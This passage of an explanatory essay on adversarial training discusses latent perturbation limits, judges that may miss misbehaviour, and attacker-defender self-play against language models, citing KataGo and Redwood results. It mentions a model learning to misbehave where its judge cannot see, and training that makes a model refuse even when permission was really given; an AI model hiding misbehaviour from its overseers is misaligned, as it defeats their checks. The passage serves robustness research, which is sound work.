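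The search may never reach the dangerous state if the limit is too small, but too large a limit may allow changes that alter what the correct output should be. DeepMind's paper warns that the altered activations might correspond to a belief that the developer wants the harmful action. Suppose a model should delete files only when the owner has given permission. A large enough δ could put the model in the state that normally follows permission, and training it to refuse in that state would teach it to ignore real permission. This is the same wrong-label problem that arises when a large norm limit lets an attacker turn a 3 into an 8.

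A developer can narrow the search by aiming for one bad output. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) looks for changes that push a model towards agreeing with statements that express undesirable traits, then trains it to keep disagreeing despite those changes. This makes the search more relevant, but the developer still has to decide how large a change to allow.

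### Whether the process can reach an end

DeepMind's paper expresses doubt that adversarial training can "bottom out" in a robust model, since it may only fix whichever kind of attack is easiest to find. The Go results fit this description closely. The paper adds that more than 9,000 papers have not solved the problem for image classifiers, and that robustness is even harder to check in text, where the search for attacks cannot follow a gradient directly.

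Training also relies on a judge, the program or person that decides whether the model's behaviour was acceptable. If bad behaviour disappears during training, the model may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge misses. More rounds with the same judge cannot show which happened. The paper therefore recommends keeping some methods out of training and using them only to check the finished model.

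The best reply is that the failures so far may reflect weak attackers in training, which researchers can improve. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and resisting any fixed attack took little. A faster and more varied search could cover far more of the possible attacks with the same computation. Redwood's contractors also repeated a few tactics against a classifier that rarely changed.

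Two methods try to train language models against an attacker that keeps adapting. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each adapts to the other. The defender became considerably more robust to adaptive attacks, especially readable ones, and keeping the attacker as a separate model was important. The method does not cover attacks made of unreadable text. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses one model for both roles. Its attacks stayed varied under self-play but narrowed to a few themes when only the attacker was learning.

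That second result is compatible with Tseng and colleagues' suspicion that self-play caused KataGo's blind spot. KataGo's copies both played to win ordinary games, whereas a language model in the attacking role has the specific task of finding the defender's weaknesses. Because the attacker and defender are the same model, they might still share blind spots, which is a reason to prefer a separate attacker.

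These methods make it more likely that training can be improved, but they do not show that it settles. The nine-round version of KataGo also looked strong against the attackers it had faced, and its weakness became clear only after Tseng and colleagues devoted a lot of computation to new ones. Language models trained against adaptive attackers also need to be tested against new attackers developed with a lot of computation.

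Training may also be worth doing even if it never settles. An attacker with limited resources may give up or choose another target once attacks take enough effort, and the results from Go, Redwood and the written-rule classifiers all suggest that training can increase the effort required. This argument is weaker when no attacker is involved, as with a familiar object in a strange place. The important quantities are then how often such inputs occur and how many of them the model gets wrong. Redwood's training did not reduce errors on ordinary stories.
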